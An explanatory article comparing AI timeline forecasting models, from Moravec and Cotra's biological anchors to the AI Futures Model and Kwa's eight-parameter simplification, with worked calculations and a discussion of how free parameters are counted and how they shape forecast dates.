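# Comparing AI timeline models that have different numbers of free parameters

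## What is an AI timeline model, and what goes into one?

An AI timeline model is a calculation that turns stated assumptions into a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for an AI milestone. The assumptions usually concern computing power, the efficiency of algorithms and the measured progress of AI systems. Such models go back at least to 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the number of operations per second in a human brain and predicted human-level machines by 2010. He later changed the date to 2040. Today's models range from simple calculations to simulations with dozens of inputs.

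Forecasters could ask experts instead of building a model, but experts' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. A 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median of 2047 under one definition of the milestone and 2116 under another. Models also rely on judgment, often heavily, but their assumptions are explicit, so a critic can change one and see how the forecast date changes.

AI timeline models forecast different milestones. Many forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Others forecast transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would rival that of the Industrial Revolution. Some newer models use narrower targets, such as the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's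 entire coding staff. A forecast of 2030 for an Automated Coder and one of 2040 for AGI may both be right.

Besides a milestone, a model has a structure and a set of numbers. Structural choices determine which quantities the model contains and which equations link them. A free parameter is a number that the structure does not fix, so someone must estimate or choose it. Some free parameters come from measurement or from a curve fitted to data. Others are judgmental inputs, whose value or range comes from a forecaster's opinion.

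### A worked example with three numbers

One of the smallest timeline models extrapolates money. In December 2025 the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, the largest model described below, put frontier AI company revenue at roughly $20 billion a year and its growth at 4.1 times a year. They then worked out when it would reach $100 trillion, which is most of the world economy. The target is 5,000 times the starting figure, and revenue after t years is $20 billion × 4.1^t, so

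t = ln(5,000) / ln(4.1) = 8.52 / 1.41 ≈ 6.0 years,

which lands around the end of 2031.

Two of these three inputs come from data, and the third is a judgment. The starting revenue is roughly known from records, and the growth rate comes from a dataset of past revenue. The target is the judgment, because nobody can look up the revenue at which AI counts as AGI. A forecaster who thought $10 trillion was enough would get 4.4 years and a date in the first half of 2030. Changing the growth rate can move the date further, even though the rate comes from data. If revenue triples each year, it reaches the original target in the autumn of 2033, and if it doubles each year, it does so in early 2038.

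The equation assumes that growth never slows, which is a structural choice. The forecasters recognized this as a problem, since every earlier technology sector that grew fast eventually levelled off. They gave the calculation some weight anyway because they thought AI could in principle do everything. But no setting of the three numbers makes the curve level off. Anyone who expects growth to level off needs a different equation, with at least one more free parameter for the ceiling.

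A single date also doesn't show how uncertain the inputs are. Forecasters usually address this with Monte Carlo simulation. They draw every input at random from its range, run the model, record the date, and repeat the process thousands of times. Suppose a forecaster allows growth of 2.5 to 5 times a year and a target of $10 trillion to $100 trillion. One draw might pair growth of 3 with a target of $30 trillion, which gives a date in late summer 2032. The next might pair growth of 4.5 with a target of $10 trillion, which gives early 2030. If a tenth of the runs reach their target before 2030, the model's probability of reaching the target before then is 10%. The model's median is the date by which half the runs have reached their target.

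Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, used this procedure in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He gave each input a triangular distribution, which needs only a lowest, a highest and a most likely value, and sampled the inputs independently. He called the assumptions behind these distributions "educated guesses". The spread of dates from such a simulation reflects the input ranges and the model's equations, but not the chance that the equations are wrong.

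### The quantities that models track

Revenue is an indirect sign of what AI can do, and most timeline models use quantities closer to the technology. One is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that took people anywhere from a second to about 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and ran 13 AI models from 2019 to 2025 on the same set. For each AI model, they fitted a curve of success rate against human completion time and found where it crossed 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best systems of early 2025, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes.

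The 50 minutes refer to the time humans need, regardless of how long the AI takes, and depend on which humans are timed. The same researchers found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make repairs to METR's own code as the people who maintained it. A 50% success rate is also low for work that someone has to rely on, and horizons at an 80% success rate were about a fifth as long.

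Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Forecasters count computing power in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, so an algorithm that reaches the same result with a third of the operations triples the effective compute of the same chips. In Kwa's 2026 model, the best AI's physical compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year for the first few years, while software efficiency starts out growing by a factor of 5 a year. Effective compute therefore starts out growing by a factor of 13 a year, and most of that growth comes from software. The measure puts better chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms on one scale, but forecasters must express every algorithmic advance as if it were extra hardware.

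Uplift is how many times more productive AI tools make the people doing AI research and development. METR's note calculates it from the share of tasks that AI has automated. If AI does a share f of the tasks in almost no time, people can spread their effort over the rest, and the work goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Kwa put f between 0.25 and 0.5 for January 2026, which implies an uplift between 1.33 and 2. At 99% automation, the formula gives an uplift of 100.

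Uplift matters because it can create a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, research improves the algorithms, and the improved algorithms make better AI. Whether to include this loop is probably the most consequential structural choice in the field, and it accounts for much of the difference in the number of free parameters between the models below. A model with the loop needs numbers for how strongly each part affects the next, few of which are easy to measure, while a straight extrapolation needs none of them.

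### The main models, from few inputs to many

METR's time-horizon extrapolation has the same form as the revenue calculation, with a starting level, a growth rate and a target. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Their target was one month of work, or 167 hours, which is 200 times the 50-minute horizon of early 2025. Reaching it takes between seven and eight doublings, or about four and a half years at seven months each. Allowing for uncertainty in the trend, they gave a range from late 2028 to early 2031. They called the extrapolation naive and warned that the growth rate could change and that real work might differ from their tasks. Growth since 2024 has looked faster, at nearer four months per doubling, and at that rate the same calculation gives autumn 2027. An AI with a one-month horizon need not be AGI or an Automated Coder,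 so anyone who wants a date for either must also judge what horizon it corresponds to.

Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, which he developed for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, use no measurements of AI ability at all. Davidson asked what someone should believe who knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that AGI had not arrived. In the basic version each year is a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, and every failed year lowers the estimate of that chance. Four inputs specify the calculation, by Davidson's own count:

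- the first-trial probability, or the chance of success in the very first trial;
- the number of "virtual successes", which governs how quickly failures lower the estimate;
- the date from which to start counting;
- the definition of a trial, which may be a calendar year, a quantity of researchers' work or an increase in computing power.

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1/(300 + n). After the 64 years to 2020, that chance is 1/364, and the chance of success in the sixteen years to the end of 2036 is about 4%. Laplace's classical version of the rule starts from a first-trial probability of one half and gives 20%, which Davidson thought far too high. His final estimate in 2021 was 8% by 2036, with a low end of 1% and a high end of 18%. He reached it by mixing several versions of the calculation, with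 weights he set by intuition. Whether those weights also count as parameters is a matter of convention.

The research institute Epoch AI published the Direct Approach in 2023. It starts from scaling laws, which relate the compute and data used to train a language model to how well the model predicts text. According to Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, Epoch used a scaling law to calculate how much scientific writing an ideal judge would have to read to be 90% sure that a machine had produced it. People are worse judges, so Epoch multiplied that length by a "human slowdown factor". If the ideal judge needs 10 pages and the factor is 10, a person needs 100. Once the length a person needs exceeds a chosen threshold, such as the length of a typical scientific paper, the AI counts as able to do science, which was Epoch's criterion for transformative AI.

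The two key unknowns are the slowdown factor, which Epoch had not measured, and the threshold. The model then converts the required compute into a date using projections of algorithmic efficiency, spending and hardware prices, which add more parameters. In 2023 the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025 and a median of 2033. Epoch regarded the required compute as an upper bound, since an AI might transform science without first learning to imitate scientists.

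Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report is older and needs more judgments, because it infers the required compute from comparisons with living things. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute that would train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, and then asked when someone could afford it. For models that resemble present neural networks her formula was

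training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α.

Here F is the number of operations the model performs per second of its experience, H is the length of experience needed for one unit of training feedback, and K·P^α is the number of such units needed to train a network with P parameters. (These parameters are the network's adjustable weights, not the free parameters of the forecast.) Cotra centred F on 10^16, about ten times her estimate for the brain. H was her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and the median for the total ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP depending on H.

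She then divided her probability among six hypotheses. She gave 20%, 30% and 15% to neural networks with short, medium and long horizons. She gave 5% to an anchor based on the computation in a human lifetime, 10% to one based on the size of the genome, and 10% to one based on all the computation in evolution. She left the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of them would be enough. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, this produced a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own date to 2040, according to the same blog's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

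Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) took the compute requirement from the same kind of comparison and added the research loop. It divides software and hardware research into many tasks, which AI takes over as effective compute grows. One input sets the gap between the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the compute needed to automate all of them. The wider the gap, the longer AI can speed up research before it can do every task. With Davidson's own settings, the model gave 2040 for AGI. Later data on compute and algorithms have moved its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

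Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts a similar loop inside a model of the world economy. One module turns investment into effective compute, another turns effective compute into automated tasks, and a macroeconomic module turns automation into output, part of which goes back into AI. The model calculates spending on AI by assuming that an imaginary planner chooses it to maximise consumption over time. Most of the other models take the growth of compute as given.

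Epoch lists a default and a range for the inputs to *GATE*. The tables for software, compute and automation have at least 17 rows, not counting those for hardware research or the wider economy. The compute needed to automate all tasks has a default of 10^36.5 FLOP, which Epoch took from Cotra, and a range from 10^33 to 10^41. The limit on how much algorithms can improve has a default of a factor of 100,000 and a range from 50 to 100 million; Epoch calls this value "highly speculative". With the default settings, *GATE* reaches AGI in 2034.

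The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon instead of comparing AI with brains. METR plotted the horizon against calendar dates, but this model uses effective compute. The forecaster chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the trend gives the effective compute at which one arrives. A parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor sets whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier or harder. A value of 1 makes the growth exponential. The AI Futures Project prefers superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less compute than the one before. It reasons that some AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite.

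The model simulates a research feedback loop around this trend. As effective compute rises, AI can do a growing share of coding tasks. Human and AI coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments a company can run. "Research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much the company gets out of each one. The results make AI software more efficient, which raises effective compute again, though each further gain is harder to find. In the model, AI can improve at research taste as well as coding, so the simulation can continue past the Automated Coder to systems far more capable than human researchers.

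The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters by Kwa's count in the METR note, compared with eight in his simplified version. Its developers said that only some of the values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Two of them, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, each entered their own values. The same equations gave a median date for the Automated Coder of late 2030 with Lifland's values and 2029 with Kokotajlo's.

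## How does a forecast change when a model gains or loses parameters?

A clean test of how parameters affect a forecast would add or remove one parameter and keep the rest of the model fixed. Two published comparisons come fairly close. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the timelines model behind its AI 2027 scenario with the larger AI Futures Model, and in February 2026, Kwa cut the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to eight. Both revisions also changed other things, whose effects on the forecast dates have to be separated from those of the parameters.

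### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

The AI 2027 forecast of April 2025 came with two timelines models. The simpler one, the time-horizon-extension model, extrapolated METR's time horizon to the level a "superhuman coder" would need, and sped up the extrapolation to account for AI's help with research. A superhuman coder is an AI that gets as much done as an AI company would with 30 times as many coders, each as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. This is a more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder.

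With every input at its median, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if the time horizon grew superexponentially, and in September 2028 if it grew exponentially. The new model, with Lifland's median inputs, predicts one in December 2031. Those inputs also imply superexponential growth, so the developers compared the new date with January 2027 and broke down the gap of about five years.

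| Change to the model | Delay to the superhuman coder |
|---|---|
| New estimates for parameters, mostly those for time-horizon growth | about 1 year |
| Weaker effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| Slower projected growth of computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments as an input to research | about 1 year |

The two years attributed to weaker automation have several causes. One is that the old model left out diminishing returns. If AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. The developers hadn't noticed this assumption. In the new model, each further gain takes more effort than the last, so permanently doubling research effort speeds up growth only temporarily.

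The old model also overestimated how much AI systems would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. It assumed that an AI halfway to the superhuman coder in effective compute would provide half of the eventual speed-up, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. If a superhuman coder made research 16 times as fast, the halfway system would make it four times as fast. The new model gives much lower speed-ups for these intermediate systems. The developers traced about half of the difference to a bug in the old code and the other half to their optimistic method of interpolation.

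Only the change in the last row of the table clearly comes from added parameters. The first and third rows, which total two years, come from new values for quantities already in the old model. The remaining two years combine the effects of a mechanism the old model lacked, a bug, and a change of judgment. Added structure therefore explains between one and three of the five years. Keeping the old equations but updating the numbers and fixing the bug would have produced a good part of the shift. The developers said that improvements to the modeling had changed their views more than anything they had observed about AI since April.

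Both the median and the spread of the forecast dates changed. The median of the new model's simulations is about five years later than the old model's, and the new model gives only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old median date.

Adding parameters had a more striking effect on the forecast of takeoff, the period between the automation of coding and superintelligence. The AI 2027 takeoff model summarized diminishing returns in one number, r. The developers inferred r from their guess about how long human researchers alone would need for the first step after the superhuman coder. With that value, each doubling of uplift took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so progress accelerated.

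The AI Futures Model calculates the same ratio from three inputs: how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than typical ones do, how quickly AI improves at choosing experiments, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With median values, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if better choice of experiments is the only thing driving progress, so the central case went from speeding up to slowing down. Progress still speeds up in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% it does so at least as sharply as in the old model. The developers thought most of the change came from the second input, which they had re-estimated from how fast AI systems have passed through the human range on other measures. Replacing one guess with three made them look for evidence about each, but it also meant that more guesses could be wrong.

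### How the AI Futures Model works

The developers describe their model in three stages. The equations are the same throughout, but different ones drive the results as AI improves.

Stage one ends with the Automated Coder. To restate METR's trend in terms of effective compute, the developers simulate how software would have advanced with only human researchers. They then extend the trend to the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need. Lifland puts that horizon at about 125 years of human work, and Kokotajlo puts it lower.

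The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as effective compute grows. Two points fix the curve: an estimate of how much AI already helps coders, and 100% at the Automated Coder. Human coders and AI then divide the work between them, and the total is

coding labour = (average over all tasks of G^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where G is the human and AI labour that goes into a task. The number ρ governs how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Economists call this a CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". The default for ρ is −2, which allows only slight substitution, so the tasks with the least labour hold back the total.

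The model raises coding labour to a power of about 0.5, which turns a hundredfold increase into a tenfold one, because a hundred coders don't finish a project a hundred times as fast as one. Another CES function combines the result with the computing power available for experiments to give the rate at which the company can run them. Computing power also has diminishing returns, with a default exponent of 0.65. The model then multiplies the experiment rate by research taste to get research effort.

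Software efficiency S then grows according to

S′ = S^(1−β) × research effort.

S′ is the increase in S per year, and β measures how much harder each further improvement gets. If β were zero, constant research effort would make software efficiency grow exponentially. With a positive β, effort has to keep rising to hold the growth rate steady. The gain in software efficiency raises effective compute, which increases the share of tasks that AI can do.

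In stage two, AI learns to do the rest of the research. In the model, people differ in research taste, and the best researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as a typical one. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces every researcher whose taste it surpasses. At first it replaces only the weakest, so the company's average taste barely changes. Once AI is better than nearly everyone, the average rises as fast as AI's taste improves. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all AI research without people.

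In stage three, more coding labour helps less and less because the company has limited computing power for experiments. The pace of progress depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months of the Superhuman AI Researcher. In others, the acceleration fades and further progress has to wait for more computing power.

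### Kwa's version with eight parameters

Kwa had written a summary of the AI Futures Model and found it very complex. He was also uneasy about how much it depended on the time horizon, since a single parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He spent about 15 hours building and writing up the smaller model in METR's note. It consists of two equations:

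S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

In the first equation, S is software efficiency, as before, and C is computing power. L is the amount of human labour and f is the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, so L/(1 − f) is human labour multiplied by uplift. The exponents α and ζ set how much research increases with more labour and with more computing power, and β again measures how much harder each improvement gets.

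In the second equation, f rises with effective compute, C × S. E (Kwa's E_hac) is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and the logistic function σ converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. The odds that AI can do a task, f/(1 − f), are therefore proportional to effective compute raised to the power v. Kwa gives his range in terms of 1/v, which he calls the slowness of automation. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to take f from 50% to 73%.

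The note lists eight assumptions.

| Assumption | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of tasks that AI could do in January 2026, f | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Labour's share in research, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Returns to labour and computing power together, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of further software gains, β | 0.3 to 1 |
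| Human labour, L | doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power, C | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029; growth then falls from 2-fold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

E doesn't need its own row because the starting value of f determines it. If AI could do 37.5% of tasks in January 2026 and 1/v is 2.85, the middle of its range, then E, the halfway point, is about 4.3 times that month's effective compute. At the starting rate of growth, effective compute would reach that level in about seven months.

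Kwa got from 33 parameters to eight by cutting whole mechanisms or replacing them with simpler ones.

| Feature | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between tasks | Slight (ρ = −2) | None |
| Ceiling on automation | The curve levels off at 105%, so AI eventually does every coding task | The curve approaches 100% but never gets there |
| Substitution between labour and computing power | CES with ρ of about −0.15 | Cobb-Douglas, the special case where ρ is 0 |
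| Research taste | A separate skill with its own equations | Left out |
| Time horizon | Sets the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs | Left out |
| Superexponential growth | Possible before the Automated Coder, and the developers' preference | Impossible unless labour or computing power grows superexponentially |

Under a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, AI would never automate every coding task, so the AI Futures Model uses a ceiling of 105%. AI then reaches 100% when an ordinary logistic curve would be at about 95%. The developers think it unrealistic that people would always remain better at some important coding tasks. Kwa thought the 105% somewhat arbitrary and preferred a model in which a few tasks are never automated, because that would make his dates later. He ruled out substitution and superexponential growth for the same reason.

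Allowing slight substitution between tasks can greatly increase a model's estimate of coding labour. If AI does 99% of the tasks instantly, coding labour rises a hundredfold without substitution and a thousandfold with ρ at −2. In Kwa's model, though, labour has an exponent of only about 0.2 in the middle of his ranges, so a tenfold difference in labour becomes a 1.6-fold difference in research. This low exponent is why he could drop the substitution parameter without changing the date much.

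The Cobb-Douglas function instead makes the forecast date earlier. It assumes that a given percentage increase in computing power always adds the same percentage to research, however few people are left to use it. The AI Futures developers chose a CES function because Cobb-Douglas implies that infinite computing power would give infinite progress even with a fixed staff, which they found implausible. Kwa found this less implausible, and added that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10-fold to 100-fold over the period, too little for the choice of function to make much difference. One of the developers replied that this isn't true of the AI Futures Model, where AI can take over coding completely, but accepted Cobb-Douglas as a reasonable approximation in Kwa's model. It is reasonable there only because Kwa had already ruled out full automation.

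Kwa also assumed that once AI can do a task, that task never delays the rest. In the AI Futures Model, automated coding starts out only somewhat faster than human coding and speeds up later. Kwa's assumption should also make his dates earlier, although he listed Cobb-Douglas as the only change that does.

Kwa left research taste out of his model, which let him use about six fewer parameters. He regarded the early forms of taste as part of the planning that coding already involves, and he ignored the later forms. As a result, the model can be used to forecast when AI will do nearly all AI research, but it isn't meant for forecasting takeoff, meaning how quickly superintelligence would follow.

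### Working the small model by hand

With two equations, a reader can roughly check how the model reaches its answer. The logistic curve becomes a straight line if the share of automated tasks is measured in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. A share of 37.5%, the middle of Kwa's range for January 2026, is ln(0.375/0.625) = −0.51 logits. A share of 99% is ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 logits. The share therefore has to rise by 5.1 logits to reach 99%.

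With 1/v at 2.85, each logit takes a 17-fold increase in effective compute. Effective compute starts out growing 13-fold a year, and ln(13) = 2.56. If that rate never changed, the climb would take

t = 5.1 × 2.85 / 2.56 ≈ 5.7 years,

which gives September 2031.

Kwa's simulation gives a later date, mainly because effective compute doesn't keep growing 13-fold a year. From about 2030, computing power grows 2-fold a year or less. If that slowdown instead starts in January 2029 and software keeps growing 5-fold a year, effective compute grows 10-fold a year from then on, and the date becomes about four months later, at the end of 2031.

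Growth in software efficiency also slows. With every input at the middle of its range, increases in computing power, staff and automation together raise research production about 2.4-fold in the first year. But software improves more than fourfold in that year, which makes each further improvement about 2.7 times as hard. Software efficiency growth falls to about fourfold a year by 2028 and, after growth in staff and computing power drops, to less than threefold by 2032. Stepping the two equations forward in this way, half a year at a time, gives a date for 99% automation between August 2032 and early 2033, depending on whether the fast growth in staff and computing power ends at the start or the end of 2029.

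The summary of METR's note gives a median of "late 2032", which fits this calculation, while the note's list of observations gives "mid-2032". Kwa didn't explain the difference, but he said he put little weight on the exact date because he hadn't thought much about the exact parameter values.

The research feedback loop affects the forecast less than one might expect. As automation rises from 37.5% to 99%, it alone increases the labour available for each remaining task about 60-fold. This increases research only 2.4-fold, because the labour increase is raised to the power of 0.21, the middle value of α. Rising computing power has a larger effect on research over the same years. The loop partly offsets the growing difficulty of software research, and the forecast date stays within a year and a half of the date from a plain extrapolation without the loop.

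The extrapolation uses only four numbers: the starting share, the slowness of automation (1/v) and the two growth rates. Of the first two, 1/v affects the date more. Moving the starting share from 50% to 25% changes the hand-calculated date from early 2031 to spring 2032, while moving 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2 changes it from the end of 2028 to spring 2034. David Rein, a colleague of Kwa's, thought 1/v was at least 2.1. Raising the bottom of the range to 2.1 would also raise its middle, which would make the date about seven months later.

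Kwa's own sensitivity analysis, in which he fixed one input at a time and sampled the others, is consistent with this. A high β and a high 1/v delay 99% automation the most, and the other inputs have modest effects. Setting β to 0.9 gives a median of 2034. Setting 1/v to about 3.6 gives a median of 2036, compared with early 2033 in the hand calculation. Slow runs have more progress left to make in the 2030s, when computing power is growing more slowly, which delays them further.

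Labour's share in research makes little difference to the forecast in Kwa's model. Labour and computing power both grow fast in the model, so research grows fast whichever of them counts for more.

### Is the conclusion robust to simplification?

Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model is complex, "but its conclusions are fairly robust to simplifications." He also wrote that any reasonable timelines model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. He used "a wall" to mean that growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, nobody makes an architectural breakthrough, and AI companies find no new way to improve performance by spending their resources.

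The medians are close, but they are for different milestones. The AI Futures Model forecasts the automation of coding in 2029 with Kokotajlo's values and in late 2030 with Lifland's. Kwa's 2032 is for the automation of 99% of all AI research and development, which includes deciding what to try next. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is a closer match, and the AI Futures Model forecasts it for 2030 with Kokotajlo's values. Kwa's model is about two years slower on that comparison, as one would expect after he removed research taste and superexponential growth. His model supports a weaker claim than the one he made, namely that nearly full automation in the early 2030s doesn't depend on those two accelerators.

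The two models are also not independent. Kwa took his ranges from other timelines models and from asking around, and he shaped the growth of computing power after 2030 to approximate the AI Futures Model's. If the larger model is wrong about how fast computing power will grow in the 2030s, the smaller one is wrong in the same way. The two could therefore agree and both be wrong. The comparison is informative about the structure that connects the inputs to the forecast date, because Kwa removed most of that structure and the median moved by only a couple of years.

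A reader of the note tried the reverse and put a parameter back, generalizing the model so that tasks AI can't do would slow research more. Economists tend to treat the size of this effect as crucial, but the change moved the forecast date by perhaps two years. The shape of the automation curve and the assumed growth of computing power seemed to matter much more, and the reader didn't know how to judge whether the curve was plausible. Kwa agreed that the shape was very important and asked for ideas about how to measure it.

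The simplification left the median forecast roughly unchanged but removed most of the long tail of late dates. With Lifland's values, the AI Futures Model's 90th percentile for an Automated Coder is 2062, so one simulation in ten takes longer than that. Nearly all of the 40 runs that Kwa plotted from the simpler model fall within a narrower range, and most reach 99% automation by the early or middle 2030s.

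One of the AI Futures Model's developers said Kwa's model seemed "implausibly confident in 99% automation before 2040" and suggested that Kwa publish his overall view next to the model's output. Kwa answered that his overall view was definitely more uncertain, but that he had no well-considered probabilities to offer. He thought he might need to build additional simple models for cases where progress takes a long time.

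Kwa defended the narrow range as an output of the model. Another reader had complained that he treated a wide spread of dates as a flaw, when the dates might really be that uncertain, and that precise models tend to make people overconfident. Kwa replied that forecasters shouldn't artificially widen a model's ranges to match their overall uncertainty. He said a mismatch more likely means the model leaves something out, and the forecaster has to decide whether it is worth including.

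He also argued that uplift is already evidence against the very late dates. Suppose AI could do at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later. That is a rise of about 0.88 logits, close to the 0.9 implied by the middle of his ranges. If the AI Futures Model had to match this rise, AI would be doing 95% of AI research by the time its time horizon reached 14 years of human work, well short of Lifland's 125 years. Even if the time horizon grew only exponentially, AI would reach that point before about 2045.

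The developer was unconvinced. He said so little was known about current uplift that it was hard to tell whether it followed a logistic curve. He also pointed out that Kwa had derived the 37.5% from an outdated uplift of 1.6-fold, and that the AI Futures Model's median was 1.8. If anything, the correction helps Kwa's case, because it implies 44% automation and a steeper rise. But the argument still depends on the curve keeping its shape for years beyond the data. Kwa accepted that it remained uncertain whether later tasks will be as easy to automate as the early ones. No parameter in his model represents this uncertainty, so sampling from the eight ranges will not show it. The developer's complaint about overconfidence is therefore valid for anyone who reads the simulated range as a forecast, which Kwa did not do.

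After talking it over, the two agreed that by the end of 2026, a forecast built directly on uplift could plausibly work better than one built on the time horizon, if better measurements arrived.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a change of similar size. These revisions, made within about three months, are nearly as large as the gap between the larger and smaller models' forecasts. Later in the year, the AI Futures Project added two more ways to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, one from uplift and one from revenue. It runs each method separately and combines the results in a weighted mixture. With these additions, the larger model includes the measure that Kwa had recommended and has become larger still. Kwa (2026) estimated in July that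 coding agents alone probably made researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive, but he did not rerun the eight-parameter model with a new starting value.

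## How are free parameters counted, and which ones matter?

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and Kwa's version has eight, but both totals depend on what counts as one parameter. Under other reasonable conventions, Kwa's version has anywhere from five to 25.

### Counting Kwa's eight

In METR's note, Kwa counted one parameter for each line in his list of assumptions. Some lines have a single number, such as the fivefold yearly growth of software efficiency. The line for staff has three: a growth rate up to 2029, the year 2029 and a growth rate afterwards. The line for computing power has six: three growth rates and three years. The other five lines give ranges. A single run of the model uses one value from each range, but the full simulation uses three numbers per range to define a triangular distribution.

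| What counts as one parameter | Count for Kwa's model |
|---|---|
| An input that varies between runs | 5 |
| A line in the list of assumptions | 8 |
| A number needed to run the model once | 15 |
| A number needed to run the whole simulation | 25 |

The right count depends on its purpose. The five ranges produce all of the spread in Kwa's dates, because the other three lines are the same in every run. But someone checking the forecast could dispute at least 15 numbers, and the year in which growth in staff and computing power drops is as much a judgment as β is.

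A modeler can also make a count look smaller by calculating one number from the others. *Least square fitting with one parameter less* (2015) discusses this in physics, where a formula can sometimes replace a computer search for the best value of a constant. In the simplest example, the formula leaves nothing to search for, but it gives exactly the same constant and the same poor fit as a search over one parameter, so the constant still counts as a free parameter. Kwa calculates E, the halfway point of automation, but this doesn't hide a parameter because his list includes the starting share of automated tasks.

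### Checking the 33

Kwa didn't itemize the larger model's 33 parameters in the note. He had earlier complained to its developers that he couldn't find an index of the variables, and then wrote his own summary, which contains roughly 20 constants. They include the shares of computing power that go to training, experiments and automated coding, three numbers for the time horizon, three for research taste, and the exponents for labour and computing power. The paths for computing power and staff, the starting values and the definitions of later milestones could easily add another dozen, so 33 is plausible as a count of single values.

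If all 33 parameters had ranges with three numbers each, the total would be 99, compared with 25 for Kwa's model. The ratio stays at about four to one, so his claim to have built a much smaller model doesn't depend on how parameters are counted.

However, three of the 33 parameters together set a single quantity, the effective compute at which the Automated Coder arrives. They are the time horizon's present doubling time, the doubling difficulty growth factor, and the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs. Kwa suspected that the growth factor also had another effect. When he raised it from 0.90 to 1.00, the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence grew from 2.7 years to more than four.

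One of the developers tested this by reaching nearly the same date with different parameter settings. With the growth factor at 0.99, the Automated Coder arrived in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. With the old growth factor and a present doubling time of 9.5 months, the dates were December 2039 and February 2044. The developer attributed the longer gap between the two milestones mainly to slower growth in computing power by the 2040s. A forecaster who entered the required effective compute directly would therefore have two fewer parameters and could still produce nearly the same forecasts.

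### What happens to a parameter that a modeler removes

Removing a parameter usually means giving it a fixed value. Kwa's simpler model fixes three of the larger model's parameters. It sets ρ to 0 in the CES function, which makes the function Cobb-Douglas, and sets the ρ for substitution between tasks to minus infinity, which rules out that substitution. It also sets the ceiling of the automation curve to 100%.

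How much harm this does depends on the value chosen. Kwa set the ρ between labour and computing power to 0, which is within the AI Futures developers' plausible range. The ceiling of 100% is a bigger change because no setting of the other inputs can undo it.

Fixing a parameter also tends to make the forecast look more certain. If part of the spread in dates comes from uncertainty about ρ, setting ρ to a constant narrows the spread even though nobody has learned anything about ρ. This is probably one reason Kwa's version, which has no doubling difficulty growth factor, lacks the larger model's long tail of late dates.

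### Why a low count can mislead

A count also treats every parameter as if it held the same amount of information. In 2018, Steven Piantadosi published a one-parameter formula that can match any scatter plot and demonstrated it on a picture of an elephant. The elephant alludes to John von Neumann's remark, which Enrico Fermi quoted to Freeman Dyson in 1953, that he could fit an elephant with four parameters.

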